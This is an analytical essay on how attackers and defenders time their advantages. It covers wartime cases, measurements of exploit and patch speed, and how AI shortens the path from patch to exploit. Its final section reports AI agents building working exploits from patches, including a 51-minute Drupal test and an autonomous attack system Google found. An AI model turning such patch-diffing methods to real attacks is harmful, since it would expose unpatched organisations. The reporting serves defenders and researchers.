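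The best time to use an advantage also depends on how much the stakes vary over time. A thief who sells stolen credit card numbers gains about as much this year as next, so in the model it is best to use the method of theft as soon and for as long as possible. For states, a few crises matter far more than everything else, which is a reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev therefore point out that a government should not judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees in quiet times, because a rival may be saving its best methods.

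They also apply the model to the trade in zero-day exploits. As more people search for flaws, someone else is more likely to find a given flaw and sell it to the intended target, which lowers persistence and encourages earlier use. The same reasoning applies when AI systems find vulnerabilities in bulk so that developers can patch them, because anyone who has stockpiled exploits for those flaws has a reason to use them before the patches arrive.

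### How well the model fits real decisions

Persistence and stealth are hard to estimate. As a benchmark for persistence, Axelrod and Iliev cite research on Chrome and Firefox, in which independent researchers rediscovered only about 3–5% of several hundred vulnerabilities over three years. For stealth, they cite a finding that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average.

One of their case studies is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It avoided detection for 17 months. They infer that it had fairly high stealth, and low persistence because it depended on four zero-day exploits at once. The stakes were also high for the United States and Israel, so under the model, it should have been used early, which is apparently what happened.

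Their own benchmark makes the low persistence doubtful. If each of four flaws had an independent 5% chance of rediscovery over three years, there would be about an 81% chance that all four stayed secret. Browser flaws may be a poor guide to industrial sabotage, and Iran could have changed its equipment. But an analyst who infers persistence from the attack itself can make almost any date look sensible.

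Axelrod and Iliev criticise China's decision to stop exporting rare-earth materials in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Manufacturers need these materials for electronics and cars, and China supplied 97% of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used a method with high persistence and very low stealth for too small a gain. Later events count against their estimate of very low stealth. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, and some foreign car factories had to stop production because they lacked the materials. The importers had seen the danger fifteen years earlier but had not built enough capacity to remove it.

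### Radar-confusing foil, 1942–1943

Britain waited more than a year to use "Window", one of its best methods against German air defences. Window consisted of paper strips coated in metal foil and cut to suit the wavelength of German radar. A bundle dropped from an aircraft spread into a cloud that returned strong echoes and hid the bombers. According to *Window and the RAF* (2011), on the history blog The History Man at Large, trials began in 1941 and the system was ready by early 1942. The Royal Air Force (RAF) first used it against Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943.

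The RAF held back Window because it feared that Germany would copy the strips and blind British radar. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that Germany had thought of the same technique and left it unused for the same reason. By mid-1943 the German bomber force was in decline and the British one was growing. A participant's account in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, describes the meeting that made the decision. Experts expected Window to cut British bomber losses by more than a third. The meeting approved its use as soon as German imitation could no longer harm the operations in Sicily, and gave the highest priority to countermeasures at home.

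Britain's reason for waiting differs from the one in Axelrod and Iliev's model. Britain was waiting until imitation would do it less harm, and secrecy about the principle mattered little because both sides knew it. One could subtract the expected harm from imitation from the gain, and Axelrod and Iliev say that the gain should include indirect losses. But only one side makes decisions in their model, and they leave the two-sided version to later work.

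Window greatly reduced losses on the first night. Twelve bombers, or 1.5% of the force, failed to return, according to the History Learning Site. The historian Alfred Price, quoted in the Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*, took 6% as the normal loss for a raid on Hamburg and estimated that Window had saved about 35 aircraft or more. Using the RAF's 5.4% loss rate on major raids in June instead gives a saving of about 31.

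The later figures below come from *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter in the Government of Canada's official history of its wartime air force, and the earlier ones from the preceding chapter.

| Date in 1943 | Raid | Share of bombers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Berlin, before Window | about 2.3% |
| 29 March | Berlin, before Window | 6.4% |
| June | All major raids, before Window | 5.4% |
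| 24 July | Hamburg, first use | 1.5% |
| 31 August | Berlin | 7.6% |
| 3 September | Berlin | 6.3% |
| October | Raids by 500 or more aircraft | about 5% |

Most of the early reduction in losses had disappeared within six weeks. Berlin was a harder target than Hamburg, but losses in the two late raids on Berlin were also at least about as high as in the worse of the two March raids there. Window probably still gave some protection, since aircraft that strayed outside its cloud suffered the heaviest losses.

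Germany adapted quickly because it already had another way to fight. Its night fighters had relied on ground controllers who used radar to guide them to individual bombers, and Window blinded that radar. But on 3 July, three weeks before the Hamburg raid, German pilots had begun trying a new method in combat, called Wild Boar. They flew freely over the target and looked for bombers against the light of the fires below, so they did not need the radar. On 31 August, German aircraft also dropped flares from above to light up the bombers.

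British planners then found a shorter advantage that they could use repeatedly. On 29 September, German controllers mistook the target and sent their fighters to Bremen while 352 bombers attacked Bochum, about 120 miles away. The RAF lost only 2.6% of the force. R. V. Jones, a scientist in British intelligence, argued that the loss was low because the raid took less than half an hour, so most of the bombers had gone by the time the controllers realised their mistake. Three short raids by smaller forces in early October lost between 0.8% and 2.7% of their bombers. Jones's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because weather and distance also affected losses, and a raid on Leipzig with about as many bombers as the Bochum raid lost 4.5%.

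Whether Britain should have used Window in 1942 depends on how Germany would have responded then. Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, said after the war that the British had chosen exactly the right time, according to an account on Weapons and Warfare. He thought German industry could have built many resistant radars if Window had appeared earlier, but had almost no capacity to spare by July 1943. If he was right, waiting made the advantage last longer once Britain used it. The model does not allow for this because it keeps stealth constant. However, this is one commander's judgement about something that did not happen, and throughout the delay Britain lost aircraft that Window might have saved.

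Estimates of what jamming achieved also need some caution, as Price warned in a paper that follows Sowrey's *Introduction by Seminar Chairman* in the proceedings of an RAF history seminar. British intelligence had credited its jamming of German radio beams with preventing another raid as destructive as the one on Coventry in November 1940. When Price later met radio operators from the German unit that led the Coventry raid, none remembered hearing the jamming. He concluded that a full moon, clear weather, weak defences and old timbered buildings better explained the destruction there. The drop in losses over Hamburg is much more direct evidence, but one night's losses are not enough to separate the effect of the foil from ordinary variation between raids.

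### Chlorine at Ypres, April 1915

The German army revealed a new method of attack in 1915 without being ready to exploit it. By about 11 April it had dug several thousand cylinders of chlorine into its front line near Ypres in Belgium, and it then waited for a suitable wind. On 22 April it released some 150 tonnes of gas towards French and Algerian troops who had no protection. Many fled or died, and a gap several kilometres wide opened in the Allied line. German troops advanced about three kilometres and stopped. The high command had regarded the attack largely as a trial and had not placed enough reserves behind it to take advantage of the gap. Estimates of deaths from gas that day range from roughly 1,000 to 5,000 or more.

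Improvised protection appeared almost at once. When the Germans released chlorine against Canadian troops on 24 April, some defenders breathed through wet cloths, and parts of their line held. British troops received cotton pads within about two weeks. By early July, the British army in France had issued flannel hoods soaked in a chemical that neutralised chlorine. Wet cloths and pads gave only partial protection, so effective protection grew over about ten weeks. Britain also copied the method and released chlorine at Loos on 25 September.

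In the model's terms, chlorine had low stealth, because a cloud of gas is obvious and cheap chemicals neutralise it. That favours saving it for an offensive with enough troops to exploit the surprise. Its persistence is harder to judge, because it depended on how far preparations had gone. The idea might have stayed usable for months, but cylinders in a front-line trench could leak, be hit by shells or be noticed by the enemy. A German deserter described the plan to the French more than a week before the attack, but Allied commanders mostly disregarded him. Once the cylinders were in place, the German army had good reason to use them soon. Its more important mistake was installing them before it had the reserves.

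The high command also wanted a trial because nobody knew how well a large gas cloud would work, and generals are reluctant to commit reserves to an untested weapon. A small trial would show how well it worked, but it would also end the surprise. The model omits this reason because it assumes that the holder already knows what the method can achieve.

### Do closing windows lead to war?

A state in decline faces a similar choice about its whole army. If it expects a rival to overtake it, it may be tempted to fight while it still has the advantage, to avoid fighting later on worse terms. Political scientists call this *preventive war*.

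Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that this temptation is stronger when conquest is easy. Suppose a state has twice its rival's forces now but will have only half as many as its rival later. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, neither state can conquer the other before or after the shift. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, the state that is stronger now could be conquered later. Small expected changes therefore cause more alarm when attack is easy, and a declining state has a better chance of stopping its decline by force. Secrecy makes matters worse because rivals who learn late of a military build-up also respond late.

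Van Evera tests his theory on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China. He reports that war was more likely when conquest was easy, and that leaders' beliefs about how easy it was had even larger effects than how easy it actually was. James Fearon argues that easy conquest should make leaders cautious. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers who gave easy conquest as a reason for restraint.

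Comparisons between long periods can show that wars and easy conquest tend to occur together. Van Evera lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war, including opportunism, secrecy and arms races. Several usually operate at once, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about windows in particular. Leaders' statements are also ambiguous, because a government that wants war for other reasons can present a closing window as its justification.

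In the subtitle of *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states jump through them. To answer that, a historian has to identify the windows before checking what states did, so that ignored windows also count. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Germany did not attack France in 1905, when Russia, France's ally, had lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution at home. Germany did go to war in 1914, when the opportunity was worse because Russia was recovering, but German generals feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. This contrast fits the model's emphasis on persistence, though historians still dispute how much that fear contributed to the war.

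Windows that pass peacefully show that an opportunity is not enough to cause a war, but it can still raise the risk. In a hypothetical example, 100 closing windows lead to ten wars, and 100 similar periods without a window lead to two. A historian who studied only the windows would find that states ignored 90% of them, while one who studied only the wars would find that ten of the twelve began in a window. Both would be right, and a closing window would still make war five times as likely. To measure the actual increase in risk, historians would need to identify windows without knowing whether war followed, and compare them with similar periods in which neither side expected to lose an advantage.

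## Measuring how fast attackers and defenders move in software

Historians seldom know exactly when a temporary advantage began or ended. Attackers and defenders are easier to time in software, where investigators and automated scanners record dates for thousands of flaws a year. Published estimates still differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Recent estimates of the median time to fix an exploited flaw range from 9 days to 87. Estimates of how long attackers took to exploit the flaws of 2018 range from about two months to more than two years.

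### What to time

A measure of speed needs a starting event, a finishing event and a population. For attackers, timing can start when a developer releases a patch or when somebody discloses the flaw, and end when someone publishes a working exploit or when the first known attack occurs. For defenders, timing can start at disclosure or when a scanner finds the flaw on a machine, and end when the owner has fixed that machine or every affected machine in the organisation.

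*Time to exploit* is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation. *Remediation time* is the time from a stated starting event until an organisation removes the vulnerability from its systems.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In some of those intrusions, one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another. The median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in instead of selling the access later. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The hand-off time matters to a company deciding how quickly to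 react to an alarm, but it is weak evidence of how soon attackers exploit a new flaw.

The best way to report either side's speed is a *survival curve*, which shows the share of cases still unfinished on each day. It can include cases that have not finished yet, which an average of completed cases leaves out. Suppose that owners fix 10% of vulnerable machines in the first week, and in the second week fix 20% of those that are still vulnerable and still under observation. The share left after two weeks is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A machine observed for only one week counts towards the 10% figure but not the 20% figure, so nobody has to guess when its owner will fix it.

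### Exploitation before a patch exists

Mandiant publishes the most widely quoted series on how fast attackers move. The figures below come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* for the years up to 2023, and from Help Net Security for later years.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
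| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The 2025 figure is minus seven days. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, writes it with the minus sign and explains that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. Some accounts wrongly give the figure as "under seven days", which suggests that attackers needed up to a week after the patch.

Time to exploit can be negative because Mandiant counts from the release of the patch. If attackers first used a flaw on 1 March and the developer released a patch on 8 March, the flaw's time to exploit is −7 days. The published figure is a mean over many flaws, so attackers may not have been a week early in a typical case. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days.

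The mean time to exploit can be far from the usual case, as it was in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant studied 138 flaws exploited that year. Attackers exploited 97 of them (70%) before a patch was available (zero-days) and 41 afterwards (n-days), yet the mean was five days after the patch. If that mean covers all 138 flaws, the n-days must have averaged at least about 17 days.

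The mean can also fall without any attacker becoming faster. If zero-days average −20 days and n-days average 20, an even mixture has a mean of 0, while a mixture with 70% zero-days has a mean of −8. Slow patching lowers the mean too. If a developer takes 60 days instead of 30 to patch a flaw under attack, that flaw's value falls from −30 to −60. Publishing the share of zero-days, with a separate curve for how soon after a patch attackers exploit the other flaws, would be more informative.

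Investigators also have to find the first attack before they can date it. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 data, notes that many first-exploitation dates never become public, or are given only as a month or a quarter. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which criminals claimed in September to have stolen data through a flaw in Oracle's business software. Mandiant then found evidence of successful attacks in August, and earlier ones may have left no trace. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed inside networks for 393 days on average, whereas companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days. When logs are kept that briefly, the record of how such intruders got in is gone long before anyone looks for it.

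Better detection can therefore make attackers seem to have sped up. TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says* reports that organisations have become better at detecting zero-days, which raised the number Mandiant counted. This probably explains part of the fall in the mean, but nobody has separated this effect from the part due to attackers.

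### Why recent flaws look faster than they are

A second series shows a much steeper fall. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a collection of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with exploits from ten sources. The collection appears to come from the Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks how soon exploits follow disclosure. The median time to exploit was 771 days for 2018, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. The share of vulnerabilities with an exploit at or before disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

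Mandiant's figure for 2018 is only 63 days, less than a tenth of the 771 days in this series. Mandiant reports the mean time from the patch, while this series reports the median time from disclosure. Mandiant also includes only flaws it has tracked in real attacks, whereas a collection of exploits may include code that nobody has used against a victim. Both series fall over time, but because the methods differ, neither can be used to confirm the size of the other's fall.

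The steeper series is also biased towards short lags for recent flaws, because it includes a flaw only once somebody has exploited it, and recent flaws have had less time to be exploited. A flaw disclosed on 1 January 2025 could not enter the series with a lag of 771 days until February 2027. The median for 2025 would therefore be far below the median for 2018 even if attackers had not changed their behaviour.

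An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that every year produces ten flaws, which attackers first exploit 0, 5, 20, 100, 300, 800, 900, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 days after disclosure. An analyst who looks at one year's flaws six years later sees all ten exploited and reports a median of 550 days. An analyst who looks after one year sees only the first five and reports a median of 20 days. The share exploited on the day of disclosure also seems to double, from one in ten to one in five, even though attackers behave the same way every year.

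The forecast based on this series has the same weakness. Mayoral-Vilches cites a curve that fits the data closely and shows the median reaching one day by 2028. But the median for 2025 is already zero, and a close fit does not remove the bias that all the medians share.

A fairer comparison gives each year's flaws the same length of time to be exploited. For example, an analyst could calculate the share of all flaws disclosed in a year that attackers exploited within 30 days of disclosure. This would also show that attackers do not exploit most flaws immediately. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, counts flaws that could be exploited remotely, had working exploit code and had been used in real attacks. There were 131 such flaws among the 25,043 disclosed in 2022 (0.52%) and 357 among the 48,172 disclosed in 2025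 (0.74%). A median time to exploitation based on these flaws would leave out more than 99% of those disclosed.

These counts still suggest that exploitation has increased. Flaws disclosed in 2025 had the least time to be exploited, so including later cases would make the rise larger. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed, serious flaws rose from 71 cases in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Better detection could explain some of this rise, but the shorter follow-up for 2025 could not. The counts do not show whether AI caused the increase.

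Late discovery of early attacks has the opposite effect on the median. When investigators find that attackers used a flaw months before its disclosure, the flaw's recorded time to exploit falls, so attackers in a recent year may look slower now than they will after more investigation. The two errors could partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much, and adjusting for only one of them won't correct the total.

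### How long organisations take to patch

The main source on defenders' speed is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, in which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By February 2026 it contained 1,517 flaws, about one in 200 of all those ever published. Verizon, a telecommunications company, uses the catalogue in its yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The 2026 edition gave a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

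Three medians for exploited flaws, from roughly the same period, appear inconsistent because they are defined differently. The 9-day figure comes from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Moody's, the credit-rating company, published the 87-day figure, and *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Moody's calculated it.

| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median |
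|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi, on Qualys data | A scanner detects the flaw on a machine | The owner fixes that machine | 9 days |
| CyberScoop, on Verizon | Apparently also at detection | The organisation has fully patched the flaw | 43 days |
| Poireault, on Moody's | Disclosure | The organisation has patched the flaw | 87 days |

Abbasi's figure is much lower than Verizon's because it counts each machine separately, whereas an organisation finishes only when it has patched its last machine. If every machine has a 95% chance of being safe within 43 days, independently of the others, an organisation with 14 vulnerable machines has only about a 49% chance of finishing by then. The median time for such an organisation to finish would be slightly over 43 days, although nearly all its machines would be safe much sooner.

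Moody's starts counting earlier, at disclosure, so its figure includes the time before an organisation learns that it has the flaw. Its data come from Bitsight, a company that rates other companies' security, and cover flaws disclosed in the two years before February 2026. Verizon's data cover more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. Organisations that pay for vulnerability scanning are probably quicker than average, which may widen the gap. The rise from 43 to 87 days therefore does not show that defenders slowed down between the two reports. It is safer to compare flaws within Moody's data, where those with no known exploitation took a median of 107 days to fix, about three weeks longer than exploited ones.

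Verizon's median of 43 days probably makes defenders look faster than they are. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws they had in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median can't cover all cases if three quarters of them were never fully fixed, so it presumably covers only those that were. In that case, organisations fully fixed only about 13% of all cases within 43 days. Some of the rest had probably been discovered less than 43 days earlier, and recent flaws cause the same problem in the attackers' figures.

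The survival curve includes these unfinished cases. The Qualys data that Verizon used measures time from when CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue. CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), citing Verizon's report, says that 60–70% of cases are still open after a week, even in strong security programmes. Abbasi reports that 35% were open after 28 days in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024, and that about 9% remained in a long tail. The median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days, so the median alone would not have shown the change.

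Qualys also publishes a curve for critical flaws in the catalogue, which shows 33% of cases still open after about 21 days and 12% after 90. The two curves can't describe the same population, because combining them would make the share still open rise from 33% on day 21 to 35% on day 28, which is impossible.

Abbasi argues that manual patching has reached a ceiling. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of cases in the data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. But by those totals, the share open after 28 days fell from about 45% to 35%, despite the setback in 2025. Part of the growth also came from Qualys covering more organisations. A much larger workload and one bad year are weaker evidence for a permanent limit than the raw totals suggest. Qualys also sells the automated patching it recommends.

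Patching speed varies so much between kinds of machine that a single limit is unlikely. Qualys studied 52 exploited flaws in detail and found that the median time to close a flaw on laptops and other user devices was consistently under 14 days, because organisations already patch these devices automatically. One flaw in the software of Cisco network equipment took a median of 232 days to close. Owners of such equipment often have to wait for a maintenance period, stop a service and install the update by hand.

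A median also doesn't show how long the slower half took. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a common toolkit for business software, the median closing time was 49 days, but the mean was 266 because some machines stayed vulnerable for much longer. An attacker who scans the whole internet will find those machines, so the late part of the curve matters more to the attacker than the middle.

### React2Shell in December 2025

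A curve can also mislead if the way of measuring changes. React2Shell is a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, that let anyone run their own code on a vulnerable server by sending it a specially made request. React's developers disclosed the flaw and released a patch on 3 December 2025. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, counted 77,664 exposed addresses on 5 December and 28,964 on 7 December.

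If the decline was exponential, the number of exposed addresses halved every

$$\frac{2 \ln 2}{\ln(77{,}664 / 28{,}964)} \approx 1.4 \text{ days}$$

This would be remarkably fast. At the same rate, fewer than one exposed address would have remained by the end of the month.

On 8 December, however, Shadowserver improved its choice of scanning targets and found more than 165,000 vulnerable addresses, most of which its earlier scans had missed. It still counted about 90,000 at the end of December. That implies a half-life of about 26 days over that period, about 19 times as long as the first estimate.

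The early fall may still have been real for the addresses in the first scans. Large hosting companies can protect many sites at once, and the most attentive owners act in the first few days. But an exponential curve can be fitted to any two counts, so they can't show whether the decline was exponential. A constant half-life would also require the remaining owners to be as likely to patch on later days as on the first, and the easiest systems are usually patched first. Heartbleed patching slowed in the same way. Its average half-life over the eight weeks from 9 April 2014 was about 30 days, but most of the fall came in the first two weeks.

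The scan of 8 December linked the 165,000 addresses to about 644,000 domain names, so repairing or neglecting one server could affect the security of many websites. The count can also fall without any patching, for example when an owner takes a server offline or a firewall blocks the scanner's test request. To measure patching, a scanner would have to repeat the same test on the same addresses over time and record separately those that stopped answering.

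### From two speeds to a window

Subtracting the attackers' figure from the defenders' figure does not give the typical window. Mandiant's −7 days and Verizon's 43 differ by 50 days, but one is a mean and the other a median, they have different starting events, and they cover different flaws. Even subtracting two medians from the same set of flaws does not give the typical window, as five invented flaws in one organisation show. All times in this example count from the release of the patch.

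| Flaw | First exploitation | Organisation patches | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 days |
| B | Day 5 | Day 40 | 35 days |
| C | Day 10 | Day 8 | 0 days |
| D | Day 40 | Day 20 | 0 days |
| E | Day 60 | Day 5 | 0 days |
| Median | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Mean | 23.2 | 20.6 | 12.8 |

Subtracting the medians gives 10 days, but no flaw had a window close to that length. Two windows lasted about a month, and the other three were zero because the organisation patched first, so the median window was zero. The organisation was exposed for 64 days in total, but subtracting the means gives −2.6 days, which suggests it was safe on average.

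The means fail because early patching of one flaw can't make up for late patching of another. If $e$ is the day of first exploitation and $r$ the day of repair, the window for one flaw is

$$w = \max(0,\; r - e)$$

The organisation patched flaw E 55 days before anyone exploited it, but this did not protect the organisation from flaw B. Subtracting one mean from the other lets those 55 days offset the exposure to B.

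Exposure also depends on how the two times are paired. If the organisation had the same five repair times but patched in order of danger, fixing A on day 5, B on day 8, C on day 20, D on day 30 and E on day 40, both medians would stay the same, but total exposure would fall from 64 days to 17. An organisation can therefore become much safer by prioritising its patches better, without changing any published measure of its speed.

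Qualys avoids this error by pairing the two times for each of its 52 flaws. For 88% of them, the average organisation took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to exploit it. Attackers had exploited 26 before disclosure and three more on the same day, so even a very fast defender could hardly have patched those in time. Defenders could have patched the other 23 first, but on these figures the average organisation was too slow for about 17 of them. One was a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software, where the first known exploitation came 71 days after disclosure and the average organisation took 242 days to fix the flaw.

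The sample favours attackers to some extent, because Qualys included only flaws with a complete record of exploitation, and it acknowledges that these tend to be the best known. The comparison also measures attackers' time only to the first victim anywhere, so a loss for defenders doesn't mean that the average organisation was attacked. Most organisations may have had months before anybody tried the flaw on them.

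The same difficulty affects a measure that Qualys calls *risk mass*, the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each stays vulnerable. This is the area under the survival curve, so it equals the harm integral if each vulnerable machine adds one unit of harm per day. For Follina, a 2022 flaw that let a Word document run an attacker's code, the average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated about 33,000 machine-days. About 36% of these came in the month before disclosure, when attackers were already exploiting the flaw, 19% in the next 23 days and 44% afterwards.

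But the harm rate changed over time. Before disclosure, a few state-backed groups used Follina against chosen targets, such as Tibetan organisations. Ordinary criminals and ransomware gangs started using it later. A machine-day in the last period was therefore probably much more dangerous for a typical company than one in the first, but it may have been less dangerous for a Tibetan organisation.

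### Protection before the patch

An owner can close a window without installing a patch by blocking the traffic that carries an exploit, switching off the vulnerable feature, or cutting the machine off from the internet. Such a measure, called a *mitigation*, leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to use. For equipment that takes months to patch, Qualys recommends adding mitigations while the patch goes through approval and waits for maintenance. Mitigations matter even more for zero-days, because no patch exists yet.

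Time to first mitigation should be recorded separately from remediation time. Suppose an organisation has 100 vulnerable machines and patches them all at the end of day 30. Without a mitigation, it accumulates 3,000 machine-days of exposure. If a firewall rule stops 90% of attacks from the end of day 1, exposure falls to the equivalent of 390 machine-days. Remediation time is 30 days in both cases, so it does not reflect the 87% reduction in exposure.

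Counting the firewall rule as a repair would cause the opposite error. If attackers rewrite their exploit to get past the rule at the end of day 10, exposure is 2,190 machine-days, most of it after the organisation thought it was safe. A useful record would give the date of the first mitigation, the share of attacks it stopped, the date it stopped working or was removed, and the date the patch was installed. The share is the hardest to know, because an owner can test a rule against existing exploits but not against future ones.

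## What AI has changed in the race between exploits and patches

AI speeds up some steps in attack and defence, but a faster step shortens the whole process only if other steps were waiting for it. Attackers have to find a flaw, build an exploit and choose targets. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and get owners to install it. By late 2026, attackers with AI could turn a published patch into a working exploit much faster than before. Defenders had gained most in finding flaws and writing patches, but much of their delay comes later, in getting owners to install the patch.

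### Finding flaws

Both sides can use AI to find flaws, and a defender's discovery can help attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the part of Google that tracks attackers, counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Some of this growth comes from how vulnerabilities are recorded. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* warns that automatic numbering can inflate the total, citing about 5,000 entries for the core of the Linux operating system, none of them a known zero-day.

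Software makers are also fixing far more flaws than they used to. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) counts 418 in a single monthly release, one of which attackers were already exploiting. The security company Brinqa reports 966 for September and attributes the record numbers to software makers' own use of AI.

The flaws that AI finds tend to be more serious. Half of those that GTIG identified as probably found by AI would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG thinks this is largely because researchers often point their AI agents at critical infrastructure. The sample is also incomplete, because public records have no standard label for AI-found flaws and cloud companies often fix them without publishing them.

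An AI agent made by Hacktron AI found one of these flaws, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven. AI helped defenders find the flaw sooner, but attackers then exploited it against customers who had not yet installed the patch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), Google regards such cases as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

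There is much less evidence that attackers use AI to find flaws nobody else knows about. In May 2026, around the time Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit would have bypassed the second login step in a tool for administering computers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use it widely, but that their errors probably interfered. Google told the tool's developer, who released a patch.

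AI can find a flaw more easily when a patch for it already exists. As Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains, finding an unknown flaw means searching a whole program, whereas a patch and its release notes narrow the search to a small amount of material. People used patches to find flaws before AI, but the work was slow and took skill.

### From a patch to a working exploit

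The most precisely timed example is a test by Miggo Security, a security company. In May 2026 the developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, announced that they would release an important security patch. Miggo's researchers prepared for it and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to study the patch as soon as it appeared. They had a working exploit 51 minutes later. Itai Goldman, the company's co-founder, writes in SC Media that a researcher had to intervene once when the agent got stuck, and estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

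AI made the work about 56 times faster if Goldman's "couple of days" means 48 hours, or about 19 times faster if it means two eight-hour working days. Both figures depend on his estimate, because nobody ran the same test without AI. His team also had notice of the release and attacked a copy of Drupal it had set up itself. The test is good evidence that skilled people with AI can sometimes build an exploit in under an hour, but it doesn't show how often they succeed or how an unskilled attacker would have done.

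Attackers may not need to see a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, who found that his own agents could locate a flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. He could have exploited it well before the public patch. This is one developer's experience, but it matters for open-source projects, whose volunteers often need to discuss a flaw among themselves before they can release a fix. If a rumour is enough, attackers can start work while every user of the software is still unprotected.

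In September 2026, Google had still seen no criminals running a fully autonomous attack, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, Google's investigators described a more automated system called exploit_agent, which they had found on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* says that systems like exploit_agent continuously watch for software updates, work out which flaw each one repaired and build an attack for it, all without human involvement.

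Google did not say how many organisations the operator had attacked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* adds that Google did not explicitly connect the stolen data to an exploit that the system had written. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee called the case the first example Google had identified of AI automating the whole sequence to gain access to organisations. So some of the attacks presumably worked, but Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* notes that Google did not demonstrate that every exploit did. Because the accounts give no time from patch to attack, the case is better evidence that attacks need less human labour than that they arrive sooner.

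Many exploits written by AI do not work. The developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of supposed exploits for them then appeared online and failed, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many others worked. Even a high rate would not necessarily protect anybody, because an attacker can test exploits privately and needs only one that works. Defenders had to check each published exploit, which took time from other work. Failed exploits can also distort measures of attackers' speed that are based on public collections of exploits. If a collection accepts untested code, a flaw can appear to have an exploit on the first day when it has none.

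### The PaperCut campaign

The most detailed timeline of a real attack comes from a campaign against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, reconstructed the timeline from the attacker's activity.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August 2026 | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and starts work |
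| 31 August, 15:18 | First list of possible targets |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at a victim in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign begins and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 installations compromised |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last observed break-in |

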